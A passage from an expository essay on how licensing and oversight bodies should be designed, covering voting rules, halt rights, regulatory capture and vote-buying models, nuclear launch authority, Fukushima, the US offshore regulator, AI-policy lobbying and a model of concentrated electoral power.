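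The same reasoning reveals a weakness in unanimity rules. If release needs all three votes, a doubtful member's vote matters only when the other two have approved. That member may reason that two colleagues are probably right and approve as well. If both kinds of error were equally bad, rational members would do this often enough to release 2.9 per cent of dangerous systems, instead of the 0.1 per cent in the table. That is slightly more than a majority rule would release. If β were above 9, doubtful members would always vote against release, and unanimity would also be the best rule. A unanimity rule therefore works as intended only if the members themselves consider a wrongful release much worse than a wrongful refusal.

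*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested how people behave when any one of them can impose an outcome on all. Its eight experiments had 1,518 participants and included scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and games for money with members of the public. People usually imposed an outcome whenever their own information made it look slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, so they imposed too often. Fear of being solely responsible for a bad result reduced this excess when only a few people could impose and they knew the stakes were high.

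In *Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation of one of these games, each player receives a private hint about which of two boxes holds a prize, along with the probability that the hint is right. Any one player can force the group to open the second box. In Baldava's fit to the data, players required about 76 per cent confidence to do so in groups of three and 77 per cent in groups of fifty, while the best strategy would require about 75 per cent and 97 per cent. These figures come from Baldava's approximations, but they suggest that players in small groups were about right and that hardly anyone adjusted for the size of a large group.

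Another objection is that much progress came from people who defied the consensus. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of the officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that applying their principle to the past might not have made things better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the principle, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped to correct them. Neither side has counted cases. The objection is also weaker for technologies that could do irreversible, large-scale harm, because a few successes cannot make up for one catastrophe.

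### One to halt, several to permit

A high *k* suits the release of something that nobody can recall, but a low *k* suits a halt, because a needless halt usually does much less harm than a missed danger. If any one of three members could order a halt, the group would miss only 0.1 per cent of dangerous systems, compared with 2.8 per cent under majority rule. This is the argument for asymmetric rights, in which one member can stop the work but several must agree to permit it.

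False alarms weaken the case for letting any one member order a halt. Most licensed systems are presumably safe, so suppose the members review 1,000 of them and ten are dangerous. If any one member can order a halt, the body stops 268 safe systems and misses 0.01 dangerous ones on average. Under majority rule, it stops 28 safe systems and misses 0.28 dangerous ones. The one-member rule therefore stops about 240 more safe systems to catch 0.27 more dangerous ones. It is worth having only if missing a dangerous system does more than about 890 times as much harm as stopping a safe one.

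If one member could halt the work for a week but only a majority could extend the halt, 240 of the 268 needless halts would end after that week, which the members could use to look for better evidence. The NRC chairman's emergency power works in a similar way. A temporary halt does little good once an engineered microbe has spread, so nearly all the protection against such microbes has to come from the decision whether to permit the work.

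Halting can also be dangerous. Closing several reactors during a cold spell could cut off heating, and stopping a clinical trial could take patients off a drug that is keeping them alive. If any one member can order a halt in such cases, the most pessimistic member decides for everyone, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and show that it is mathematically the same problem with the sign changed. Their examples include vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. In 2011 the United States defended its veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that it would impede peace talks.

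A member can also halt a project and then offer to let it continue in return for something else. Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* reports an experiment in which individuals rejected more offers under unanimity rule than under majority rule, and groups suffered more costly delay. Blinder and Morgan's students, who had nothing to bargain over, showed no such delay. A body that lets each member halt a project can limit this abuse by requiring written reasons and barring a second halt on the same evidence.

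### Nuclear launch authority

The US president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military advisers or Congress, and the advisers must transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). Using a nuclear weapon is about as irreversible as an action can be, so the arithmetic would seem to favor requiring the consent of many people rather than one.

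Carrying out a launch order takes more people than giving one. In a missile launch centre, for example, two officers must act together. They check whether the order is genuine but have no vote on whether it is wise. If each officer independently mistook a false order for a real one once in a thousand times, both would be wrong about the same false order once in a million times. This check protects against an unauthorised launch, but it does almost nothing about a president who gives a genuine order by mistake. Officers may, however, refuse an illegal order.

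The United States lets the president alone order a nuclear strike because deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that the country would retaliate, and a president might have only minutes to decide before incoming missiles landed. Requiring several people to consent would make a wrongful failure to retaliate more likely. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says sole authority was also meant to keep rogue commanders from launching weapons themselves. Without it, there could have been a polyarchy, in which anyone with access to the weapons could launch them. Sole authority gives the decision to one person, as would a rule that the tallest member of a group decides.

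Neither reason applies well to a first strike, where there is usually time to consult. Dumbacher writes that current reform proposals focus on preventing an unwise first strike. One possible design would let the president order retaliation alone but require other people's consent for a first strike. Officers would then need a reliable way to distinguish a first strike from retaliation under pressure.

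Experts disagree about whether Congress could legally impose such a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the president's authority as inherent in the role of Commander in Chief, which suggests that dividing it might require a constitutional amendment. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the authority largely to policy tradition, beginning with a 1948 National Security Council paper, and a tradition is easier to change than the Constitution.

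### The proposed Life Sciences Research Security Board

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced in March, would create a nine-member Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency within the executive branch. The board would review federal funding for high-risk research, such as experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Its decisions to permit, pause or require changes to such research would be binding, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site.

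The president would appoint all nine members of the board without regard to party, for at most two four-year terms. They would include the board's executive director, five life scientists from outside government and two outside experts in national security. A majority of the members could add new pathogens or kinds of research to the list that the board reviews. The five scientists are a majority, so by voting together they could expand the list or block any expansion.

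If a majority also decided on individual grants, and each member independently erred 10 per cent of the time, the board would err in about 0.09 per cent of cases in either direction. Real rates would be much higher, because five people with similar training will share some blind spots. Wrongly funding an experiment that starts a pandemic is also far worse than wrongly refusing a useful one, but a majority rule would treat the two errors alike. Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning would therefore support requiring six or seven votes to approve the most dangerous experiments.

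The board would form the upper level of a hierarchy. Agencies would refer proposals to it, and a project would receive funding only if both the agency and the board approved. But the board's authority would cover only federally funded research. Privately funded laboratories and laboratories abroad could proceed without its approval, so the unilateralist's curse would still apply outside the scheme.

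The Senate's homeland security committee reported the bill without amendment in September 2025. In June 2026, PolicySoup still listed it as waiting on the Senate calendar and the House version as in committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes one of them first.

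## How capture works on one decision-maker and on several

A firm that expects to lose an honest vote can try to change how the members vote. Suppose the firm in the running example knows that its system has a serious fault and wants the licence anyway. It would have to sway one person if a single administrator decides, or three if a five-member commission decides by majority vote. Whether this makes the commission safer depends on how the firm exerts its influence and on who chose the members.

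### Payments, jobs, threats and information

If one side cheats on a secret bribe, the other cannot go to court. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, compare bribes with the promise of a well-paid job after the official leaves government, a practice known as the revolving door. The job can work better because it is public. When a firm hires retired officials on good salaries, those still in office can see that it rewards its friends. De Chiara and Schwarz add that hiring lenient regulators can become the custom of an industry, so the two sides may never discuss a deal, which leaves no explicit bargain for an investigator to find.

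The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gives the example of Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines. He joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. As commissioner, he had launched a plan to promote biosimilars, which are cheaper near-copies of biological drugs, and Pfizer is a leading maker of them. This doesn't prove that he and Pfizer had a deal, since lowering drug prices was a sensible goal for any commissioner. An agency that bans its officials from moving to companies they regulated may also struggle to hire people who understand the industry.

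Threats can sway officials who would refuse any payment. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models politicians who want re-election and always choose good policies as long as nobody can harass them. Once a pressure group can, even honest and able politicians choose bad policies in some circumstances. Commissioners don't stand for election, but a firm can sue them, attack them in the press or ask friendly legislators to cut their budget. *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) studies groups that use bribes and threats together, and finds that threats make public office less attractive to able people, so some of the damage occurs before any particular decision comes up.

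The firm can also influence a decision by choosing which of its test results to stress. An official who relies on those results may rule in the firm's favour without gaining anything personally.

Agencies sometimes depend on firms for money too. The FDA gets a little under half of its budget from fees. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that applicants' fees pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work, but that figure fits the drug programme better than the whole agency. The FDA negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports to it on whether reviewers met their deadlines.

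### What a majority costs

Suppose each decision-maker will approve the release of a dangerous system only if paid at least *b*. The minimum cost of buying approval is then *b* for a single administrator and 3*b* for a majority of a five-member committee. More generally, if release requires *k* of *n* votes, the minimum is *kb*. A rival firm that wants to keep the system off the market must buy *n* − *k* + 1 votes, which costs at least (*n* − *k* + 1)*b* if members also need *b* to refuse a system they think safe.

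| Rule for release | Price of a release | Price of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator | *b* | *b* |
| Three of five | 3*b* | 3*b* |
| Four of five | 4*b* | 2*b* |
| All five | 5*b* | *b* |

Stricter rules make approvals harder to buy but refusals easier to buy. Similarly, if any one member can order a halt, a competitor could buy one for *b*, while the licence holder would have to pay 5*b* to be sure of avoiding it.

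Members will not all have the same price, and the firm can choose the cheapest three. If the five would change their votes for nothing, $10,000, $20,000, $200,000 and $300,000, a firm with $30,000 could always buy a majority. If one of the five were picked at random to be the sole administrator, the same firm would fail two times in five.

If a commission's chair controls the agenda, a firm may need to buy only the chair, at price *b*, to keep a halt order from a vote.

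The multiplication by three also applies only to payments and jobs, which the firm must provide to each member separately. A campaign to cut the agency's budget or a misleading test report affects all five members at once. If the firm uses threats or information, capturing a commission may take hardly more money or effort than capturing a single administrator.

### Paying only for decisive votes

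An outsider may not even have to pay the 3*b*. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from others can control a committee's vote at no cost. The paper's 2004 version illustrates this with a property developer who wants three neighbours to sell their shared green space for far too little. The same scheme works just as well on a licensing commission.

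Take five members, three of whom must vote for release. Each would suffer a loss worth 100, in conscience and reputation, if the dangerous system went out, so without interference all five would refuse it. The firm now promises each member 1 for a vote in favour, plus another 100 if that vote proves decisive. A vote in favour is decisive only when exactly two of the other four members also vote for release. A member who considers the offer faces these results:

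| Other members voting for release | Member votes against | Member votes for, without the offer | Member votes for, with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | −100 | 1 |
| Three or four | −100 | −100 | −99 |

With the offer, voting for release is better by 1 in every row, so all five members vote for it. The release would have passed even if any one member had voted against it, so no vote was decisive and the firm owes 5 in total. Buying three votes outright would have cost at least 300. Buying a single administrator, whose vote is always decisive, would have cost at least 100, about twenty times as much as capturing the commission.

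Each member ends up with −99, although all of them could have had 0 by refusing together. A meeting beforehand doesn't help, because a member who has promised to vote against still gains 1 by breaking the promise.

The scheme works only if the firm can see how each member voted, because otherwise it can't tell whose vote was decisive. The NRC, for example, publishes its commissioners' votes. The members must also believe that the firm would pay. If the vote came out three to two, all three supporters would have cast decisive votes and the firm would owe 303, so members wouldn't believe a poor or unreliable briber. Dal Bó suggests that a corporation that deals with one committee after another over decades has reason to build a reputation for keeping its word. A public record of hiring former officials would presumably help it build that reputation.

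The basic version also assumes that members care about the outcome but not about how they voted, that they cannot make binding agreements with each other, and that only one outsider makes offers. Dal Bó gives no example of a firm using the scheme on a regulator, but he thinks it could help explain why some interest groups obtain political favours worth far more than they spend. One alternative explanation is that the spending and the favours have little to do with each other.

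A briber can also succeed with simpler promises. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, find that the cheapest way to guarantee a result is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority of the members. Each accepts because the proposal looks certain to pass anyway.

### Making votes expensive again

Requiring unanimity defeats the scheme, because every vote for release is then decisive and the firm must pay 500. A weaker rule also works if some members would never take a bribe. If one of the five members is like this, requiring four votes makes each of the other four decisive, and the firm must pay 400.

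Secret ballots also help. The firm can then base payment only on the result, so it has to promise three members 100 each if the release passes, which brings the price back to 300.

The argument for open voting is that a member who supports a bad release should suffer for it personally. Suppose a member who does so loses 10 in reputation, whatever the result. The firm can still buy four members so that no single vote is decisive, but it must now pay each of them about 10, or 40 altogether. If the ballot is secret and the public blames the whole commission for a bad release, each of the three members the firm needs will want 110, or 330 altogether. Under these assumptions, buying votes is as expensive under open voting as under a secret ballot only when the loss of reputation, which is the same under both systems, reaches 300.

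Another advantage of open voting is that the public can remove the members who voted badly and keep the rest. Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless observers can recognise bad votes and punish them severely. Few members of the public could judge a vote on a reactor's cooling system, so the case for secrecy seems fairly strong for technical regulators. A commission could vote in secret and still publish its joint reasons.

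Louis-Sidois and Musolff also find that transparent voting and larger committees lower the price of capture. Committee size involves a tradeoff, because larger committees make fewer honest mistakes. In their model, the price rises when a decision requires a large majority and the members differ from each other.

Members can protect themselves by binding each other, for example by signing an enforceable pact to fine anyone who votes for release, roughly as a disciplined political party does. Dal Bó considers a lighter version in which members first vote in secret on whether to switch to unanimity. The firm can then no longer capture them almost for free, but how much it must pay depends on how many members must agree to the switch. If all five must agree, the firm can block the switch by fully compensating one member, at a cost of 100. If any one member can force the switch, the firm has to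 pay all five in full. In practice, that last rule would let any member veto a project they disliked.

### Splitting information between regulators

Designers can also divide information among regulators. Laffont and Martimort (1999) argue in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that splitting monitoring among several self-interested regulators can leave each with less room to make corrupt deals. In their account, a firm captures a regulator by paying it to conceal a discovery that the firm wants hidden.

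A simplified example shows why splitting helps. A licence for a faulty system is worth 100 to the firm. The government can detect the fault with a laboratory test or a search of the firm's incident records. Each method finds proof half the time, independently of the other, and an inspector can hide proof but cannot invent it. One inspector with both methods finds proof in 75 per cent of cases. The firm will pay up to 100 for silence, so the government must pay the inspector 100 for each report of a fault, or an average of 75 per faulty system.

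The government could instead give each method to a different inspector. If both find proof, neither can sell silence to the firm, because the other's report would still block the licence. The government can therefore pay 100 when only one inspector reports and a token sum when both do. Exactly one inspector finds proof in half of all cases, so the average reward falls to about 50. Bribing both inspectors would cost the firm 200, because each would want the 100 paid to a sole reporter, and the licence isn't worth that much.

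The saving disappears if the inspectors collude. When both have proof, one could hide it so that the other collects 100, and they could split the money. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, says the major weakness of such arguments is their assumption that separate regulators will not collude. He thinks collusion will usually be imperfect if neither regulator knows what the other has found. He also warns against having two regulators supervise each other, because they can easily trade favours.

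Splitting authority also means the government must find and pay more regulators, keep them apart and accept worse coordination. Laffont was writing about poor countries, where he thought capture was a bigger problem but trained regulators were scarcer. He recommended fairly centralised regulation of technical industries at first, with more division later. The same advice might suit a new technology that few people outside the industry understand.

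In hazardous industries, oversight can be split naturally between inspection before an accident and investigation after one. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) models these two jobs for a firm that may have skimped on safety. If one agency does both, the firm can spread its bribes over more occasions, and small bribes are easier to hide. If the cost of hiding a bribe rises with its square, for example, hiding two payments of 5 costs half as much as hiding one of 10. If separate agencies do the two jobs, the first risks the second uncovering both the poor safety and the bribe.

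Canada made this kind of split in aviation. Its Department of Transport had set safety standards, licensed airlines, run airports and investigated crashes, including crashes where its own rules might have been at fault. The government moved the investigations to an independent board. The US Department of Energy instead combined the office that wrote its safety policy with the one that oversaw safety, and Hiriart and colleagues doubt that this was wise.

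The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny make an opposing argument. They say that when several officials control one firm and each sets a bribe without regard to the others, the total becomes excessive. Hiriart and colleagues reply that this model leaves out what a government could do to stop the officials, but they accept that it may describe countries with weak institutions.

In at least one case, investors seem to have expected splitting a regulator to reduce capture. *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?* uses share prices to examine how investors reacted when the United States divided its maritime regulator into two agencies. It finds strong evidence that they considered the split bad for ocean carriers, as Laffont and Martimort's theory predicts. However, investors may have been wrong about how the new agencies would behave.

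### When one person appoints everyone

Voting rules and separate agencies both lose much of their value if the same person picks all the members. Suppose that a minister appoints a three-member board and that there is a 5 per cent chance the industry has captured the minister, who then fills all three seats with its friends. Captured members approve everything, while honest ones still misjudge 10 per cent of cases. Under unanimity, the board releases

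0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 0.051,

or 5.1 per cent of dangerous systems. No voting rule that allows releases at all can push the figure below 5 per cent, and adding members chosen by the same minister won't do so either. If three separate people each appointed one member, with the same 5 per cent risk, the results would be much better under unanimity but only somewhat better under majority rule.

| Rule for release | Dangerous systems released, one appointer | Dangerous systems released, three appointers |
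|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Two of three | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| All three | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Letting an outside appointer fill one of the three seats, while the minister fills the other two, protects the public only when the outsider's consent is necessary. If the vote must be unanimous, the share of dangerous systems released falls to 0.9 per cent, because a captured minister no longer controls every vote. Under majority rule the share rises from 7.7 to 8.4 per cent, because the minister's two members can still outvote the outsider and the second appointer is one more person whom the industry might capture.

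### Japan after Fukushima

Japan had two layers of nuclear regulation when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency reviewed reactors and was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked the agency's reviews. The prime minister appointed its five members with parliament's consent. On paper, this two-layer hierarchy should have let very few dangerous systems through.

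Parliament set up an independent inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist. Its 2012 report called the accident man-made and described the relationship between the regulators and the industry as regulatory capture. The agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut all power at the plant. It also knew that the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had done nothing about this, but it gave no specific order to fix the problem. In 1993, the five-member commission had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, then asked the operators themselves to write the justification for not doing so. Both bodies relied on the industry's expertise, so the second check added much less than an independent one would have.

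After Three Mile Island, American reformers wanted to replace five nuclear commissioners with one administrator. By contrast, in September 2012 Japan replaced its two nuclear safety bodies with a five-member Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. Most of the authority's first staff came from the old agency. Japan also introduced tougher safety standards, applied them to existing reactors and restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so any improvement could come as easily from those changes as from having five members.

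The new authority has shown some independence. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, its first such refusal under the new standards. But the government still chooses the authority's members. In 2014 it appointed Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had been a director of an industry association and had received research money from nuclear companies. Critics said this undermined the reform. In 2023 the authority approved new rules that would allow some reactors to run for more than 60 years. The vote was four to one, so a unanimity requirement would have blocked the rules. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who dissented, said that no new scientific or technical finding had prompted the change.

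### The American offshore oil regulator

From 1982 the US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and enforced drilling safety rules. In May 2010, a month after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, a report by the Interior Department's inspector general described an inspector in Louisiana who had inspected one company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and had reported no violations. Although he worked for a large agency, he was in effect the only decision-maker for those inspections.

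In 2010 and 2011, the Interior Department split the service into one office for revenue, one bureau for leasing and environmental reviews, and another for safety enforcement. Reviews inside the department and by a presidential commission had called for separating safety enforcement from lease sales, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*.

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order reversing part of the split by putting leasing and safety back into one bureau, the Marine Minerals Administration, under one director. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* (2026) keeps the revenue office separate and leaves the existing safety rules in force. It argues that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems and made inspectors harder to deploy. It also maintains that the root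 causes of the disaster were mainly failures by companies, and that the old agency's structure was not to blame.

That argument is inconclusive, because the companies may have caused the blowout while a badly organised regulator missed chances to prevent it. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, reports that critics have asked Congress's auditors to examine whether the merger removes the firewall between developing the seabed and overseeing safety. The administration had also proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 per cent, which could weaken inspections under any structure.

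The order gives the new director until about April 2027 to finalise the organisation, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement. The director could use those lines to rebuild some of the separation inside the bureau, but will be responsible for both safety and the administration's goal of producing more energy, and will report to the same assistant secretary on both. The old separation was never very secure, because it was created by a secretary's order and a later secretary could end it by order.

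### Industry influence on AI policy

Research on capture in AI policy has mostly examined how rules get written, since few bodies yet license AI systems. Kevin Wei and colleagues, at RAND and elsewhere, interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, to none at all or to rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and nine the management of information. These were the impressions of a small group, formed before most of the present rules existed. Still, hardly any of these channels becomes harder to use when a regulator has more members. For example, a company that shapes the agenda influences every member's vote.

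The AI Now Institute raised similar concerns at about the same time about a possible AI regulator modelled on the FDA. It pointed out that consulting firms often work for a regulator and for the companies it regulates at once, which matters if the regulator relies on outside audits. It also noted that companies can pay far more people to follow the drafting of rules than consumer groups can. According to OpenSecrets, which tracks American lobbying disclosures, 648 companies lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. Companies can also seek influence by spending on elections.

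In Europe, the dispute has been about access to the people who draft the rules. The European Commission asked a small group of independent experts to write a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. About a thousand people and organisations could comment, but the companies that build the models also had their own workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that this access let the companies weaken the code. But the drafters needed technical knowledge that only those companies had. The industry evidently did not get everything it wanted, since the final text required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and Meta refused to sign it.

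## A model of how much power the winner of an election should hold

People who want an office for its own sake may mislead others to get it, even if no one outside the institution bribes, threatens or lobbies them. The temptation grows with the power of the office. In *Political Selection and the Concentration of Political Power*, Grunewald, Hansen and Pönitzsch (2015) study this problem in elections, where voters cannot easily tell able candidates from ambitious ones, and ask how much power the winner should hold and how much the loser should keep.

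In the model, concentrated power does harm only by distorting what candidates promise in their campaigns. The model has no regulated firm, and nobody in it pays or threatens anybody, so this harm does not include the harm from capture.

### Two candidates and a risky reform

Suppose two candidates for governor must each propose either to overhaul the state's hospitals or to leave them as they are. An overhaul costs voters *c* and brings them a benefit of 1 if it works and nothing if it fails. A candidate's ability, *a*, is the probability that their own overhaul would work, so voters can expect to gain *a* − *c* from it. If *c* is 0.6, a candidate with ability 0.8 should go ahead, for an expected gain of 0.2, and a candidate with ability 0.5 should leave the hospitals as they are.

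Only the candidates know their own ability and motives. A share *μ* of them are self-interested and value each unit of power at *θ*, their office motivation, in addition to the good or harm their policies do. The others are public-spirited and care only about what their policies do. The conflict of interest between voters and candidates grows with both *μ* and *θ*.

Voters see the two binding proposals and choose a winner. The winner gets a power share of *ρ*, the loser gets 1 − *ρ*, and each carries out their own proposal to that extent. If *ρ* is 0.7 and only the winner proposed an overhaul, 70 per cent of it goes ahead. Grunewald and colleagues regard Britain as close to full concentration (*ρ* = 1), while Switzerland and Belgium spread power much more widely.

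A self-interested candidate with a power share of *π* gets *π*(*a* − *c* + *θ*) from proposing an overhaul and *πθ* from proposing the status quo. Candidates therefore care about the results of their own policies but not about what their opponents do with power. This assumption is somewhat harsh, because a candidate who also cared about their opponent's results would be less eager to keep a more able rival out of office.

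In equilibrium, no candidate proposes a partial overhaul, although the model allows it. Able candidates want a full overhaul, so voters would take a partial one as a sign of low ability, and it would win fewer votes than the status quo. This result depends on what voters infer from an unexpected proposal. Grunewald and colleagues make the standard assumption that voters attribute it to the kind of candidate with the most to gain from making it.

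### Who bluffs

If voters could see candidates' ability, bluffing would be pointless. Candidates with ability above *c* would propose the overhaul, everyone else would propose the status quo, and voters would do best to give the winner all the power. Public-spirited candidates behave this way even when voters can't see their ability, because they gain nothing by doing otherwise.

Self-interested candidates have something to gain from proposing an overhaul, because voters prefer candidates who propose one, who are more able on average. A self-interested candidate whose ability is just below *c* would do only slight harm with an overhaul, and the extra power matters more to him than that harm, but the harm would matter more if his ability were much lower. Self-interested candidates therefore propose the overhaul if their ability is above a cutoff, *α*, which is lower than *c*. Those with ability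 between *α* and *c* propose it even though they expect it to do more harm than good.

To find the cutoff, let *K*(*α*) be the share of all candidates who propose the status quo. A candidate who proposes the overhaul gets *ρ* against one of them. Against another reformer the voters choose at random, so the candidate gets 1/2 on average. The expected power share from proposing the overhaul is therefore 1/2 + *K*(*α*)(*ρ* − 1/2). Proposing the status quo brings exactly *ρ* − 1/2 less, whatever *K*(*α*) is. A self-interested candidate at the cutoff is indifferent between the two proposals, so

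(*ρ* − 1/2)*θ* = [1/2 + *K*(*α*)(*ρ* − 1/2)](*c* − *α*).

The left side is the value of the extra power. The right side is the harm the candidate expects to do, which is the expected power share times the loss per unit of power. When *ρ* is 1/2, the left side is zero, so *α* equals *c* and nobody bluffs. As *ρ* or *θ* rises, *α* falls and less able candidates start to bluff.

If enough poor candidates bluff, the average overhaul does as much harm as good, and voters no longer have a reason to prefer it. They then sometimes choose the status-quo candidate, which makes bluffing less rewarding and stops it from spreading further.

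### Empowerment, discipline and selection

As long as bluffing stays below that limit, the voters' expected gain is

*W* = [1 + 2*K*(*α*)(*ρ* − 1/2)] × *z*(*α*),

where *z*(*α*) is the expected gain from the proposal of a candidate picked at random. The bracket shows how much the election improves on a random pick.

If candidates behaved as before, a higher *ρ* would enlarge the bracket by giving more power to the candidate voters prefer. This is the empowerment effect. But a higher *ρ* also makes winning more valuable, so more self-interested candidates propose harmful overhauls, which lowers *z*(*α*). This is the disciplining effect. These bluffers also make reformers as a group more like the other candidates, so a vote for a reformer does less to put an able person in charge. This is the selection effect. The 2015 paper treats the last two effects as a single selection effect, while a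 later version of the model separates them.

Sharing power equally (*ρ* = 1/2) is never best for voters. Raising *ρ* slightly always helps them, because the first candidates to bluff have abilities just below *c* and do almost no harm. As *ρ* rises further, each new bluffer is less able than the last and has more power to do damage if elected. Whether the damage outweighs the benefit before *ρ* reaches 1 depends on the conflict of interest.

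Grunewald and colleagues prove that the voters' gain has a single peak. The peak is at *ρ* = 1 only if *θ* is below some threshold, and the threshold is lower when more candidates are self-interested. Above the threshold, the best *ρ* falls as either *θ* or *μ* rises. The proof requires some regularity in how ability varies among candidates, and many common distributions meet this condition. An earlier version of the paper, *Political Selection and the Concentration of Political Power*, also found that stronger office motivation lowers the best level of concentration.

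Concentrating power can bring more able people into office while making policy worse. The candidates who start to bluff when *ρ* rises a little from 1/2 are not able enough to carry out a worthwhile reform, but they are more able than the average candidate, and bluffing helps them win. As *ρ* rises, the chance that the winner is public-spirited falls throughout, and so does the expected value of the winner's policy. A country that judged its constitution by its leaders' ability could miss this decline.

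### A worked example

Let the cost of the reform be 0.6, let half of all candidates be self-interested, and let ability be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then

*K*(*α*) = 0.3 + 0.5*α* and *z*(*α*) = 0.08 − 0.25(0.6 − *α*)².

Under equal sharing no candidate bluffs, and the voters' expected gain is 0.08 however much the candidates want office. Voters would do equally well by choosing a governor by lot. If they could see the candidates' ability and gave the winner all the power, they would gain 0.139.

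Start with a weak office motivation, *θ* = 0.3, and give the winner everything. The indifference condition becomes

0.15 = [0.5 + 0.5*K*(*α*)](0.6 − *α*),

and *α* = 0.4 solves it, since *K*(*α*) is then 0.5 and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Self-interested candidates with abilities between 0.4 and 0.6 bluff, and they make a fifth of all reform proposals. A randomly picked candidate's proposal is worth 0.07 instead of 0.08, but the election multiplies this by 1.5, so voters gain 0.105. No lower *ρ* does better.

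At *θ* = 0.6, voters gain less under winner-takes-all than under equal sharing. The cutoff falls to about 0.17, and bluffers make more than a third of the reform proposals. The value of a random candidate's proposal drops to 0.033 and the election multiplies it by only 1.38, for a gain of 0.046, so voters would do better to choose the winner by lot. If candidates had kept behaving as they do under equal sharing, giving the winner all the power would have raised the gain from 0.08 to 0.128. The best *ρ* is about 0.63, which keeps the cutoff near 0.47.

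When *θ* is 1 and the winner's share exceeds about 0.84, bluffing reaches its limit. Almost every self-interested candidate proposes the overhaul, and the proposed overhauls are worth nothing on average. When *ρ* is also 1, voters choose a reformer over a status-quo candidate only about 84 per cent of the time, and their expected gain is zero.

| Office motivation *θ* | Best power share *ρ* | Gain at the best *ρ* | Gain if winner takes all | Gain under equal sharing |
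|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.086 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.080 |

Full concentration is best only when *θ* is below about 0.33, and it is worse than equal sharing when *θ* is above about 0.45. At *θ* = 0.6, moving from equal sharing to winner-takes-all raises the chance of a self-interested winner from 50 to 61 per cent. As *ρ* increases, the winner's average ability rises very slightly from 0.62, then falls to 0.59.

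The table also shows that when *θ* is 0.6 or 1, voters do only slightly better with the ideal *ρ* than with equal sharing, but much worse when the winner gets all the power. Suppose the people writing a constitution think *θ* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1. Winner-takes-all then brings voters an average gain of about 0.05, and equal sharing brings 0.08. The best compromise is to give the winner about 58 per cent of the power, for an average gain of 0.084. That share is much closer to the best one for the ambitious candidates than to the best one for the modest candidates.

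A larger share of self-interested candidates has a similar effect to stronger motives. If the share is four-fifths instead of half, full concentration stops being best at *θ* = 0.25. At *θ* = 0.3, the best *ρ* is then about 0.81, which gives a gain of 0.093, compared with 0.089 under winner-takes-all. Grunewald and colleagues label their plots with a share of four-fifths, but at that value their line for *θ* = 0.6 would contradict their text, so the label is probably a misprint for one half.

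With these abilities and costs, the model's assumptions hold only if more than about 44 per cent of candidates are self-interested. Below that share, voters would rightly prefer reformers even if every self-interested candidate bluffed, so the limit on bluffing would disappear.

### Sharing power without sharing the spoils

The results so far assume that a loser who keeps 30 per cent of the power also keeps 30 per cent of the personal benefits of office. In practice, the winner may get most of the benefits, such as the residence and the staff, even when power is shared. A later version of the model allows for this, which changes the conclusion. If the loser's share of the benefits is small enough, full concentration of power is always best, however strong the conflict of interest.

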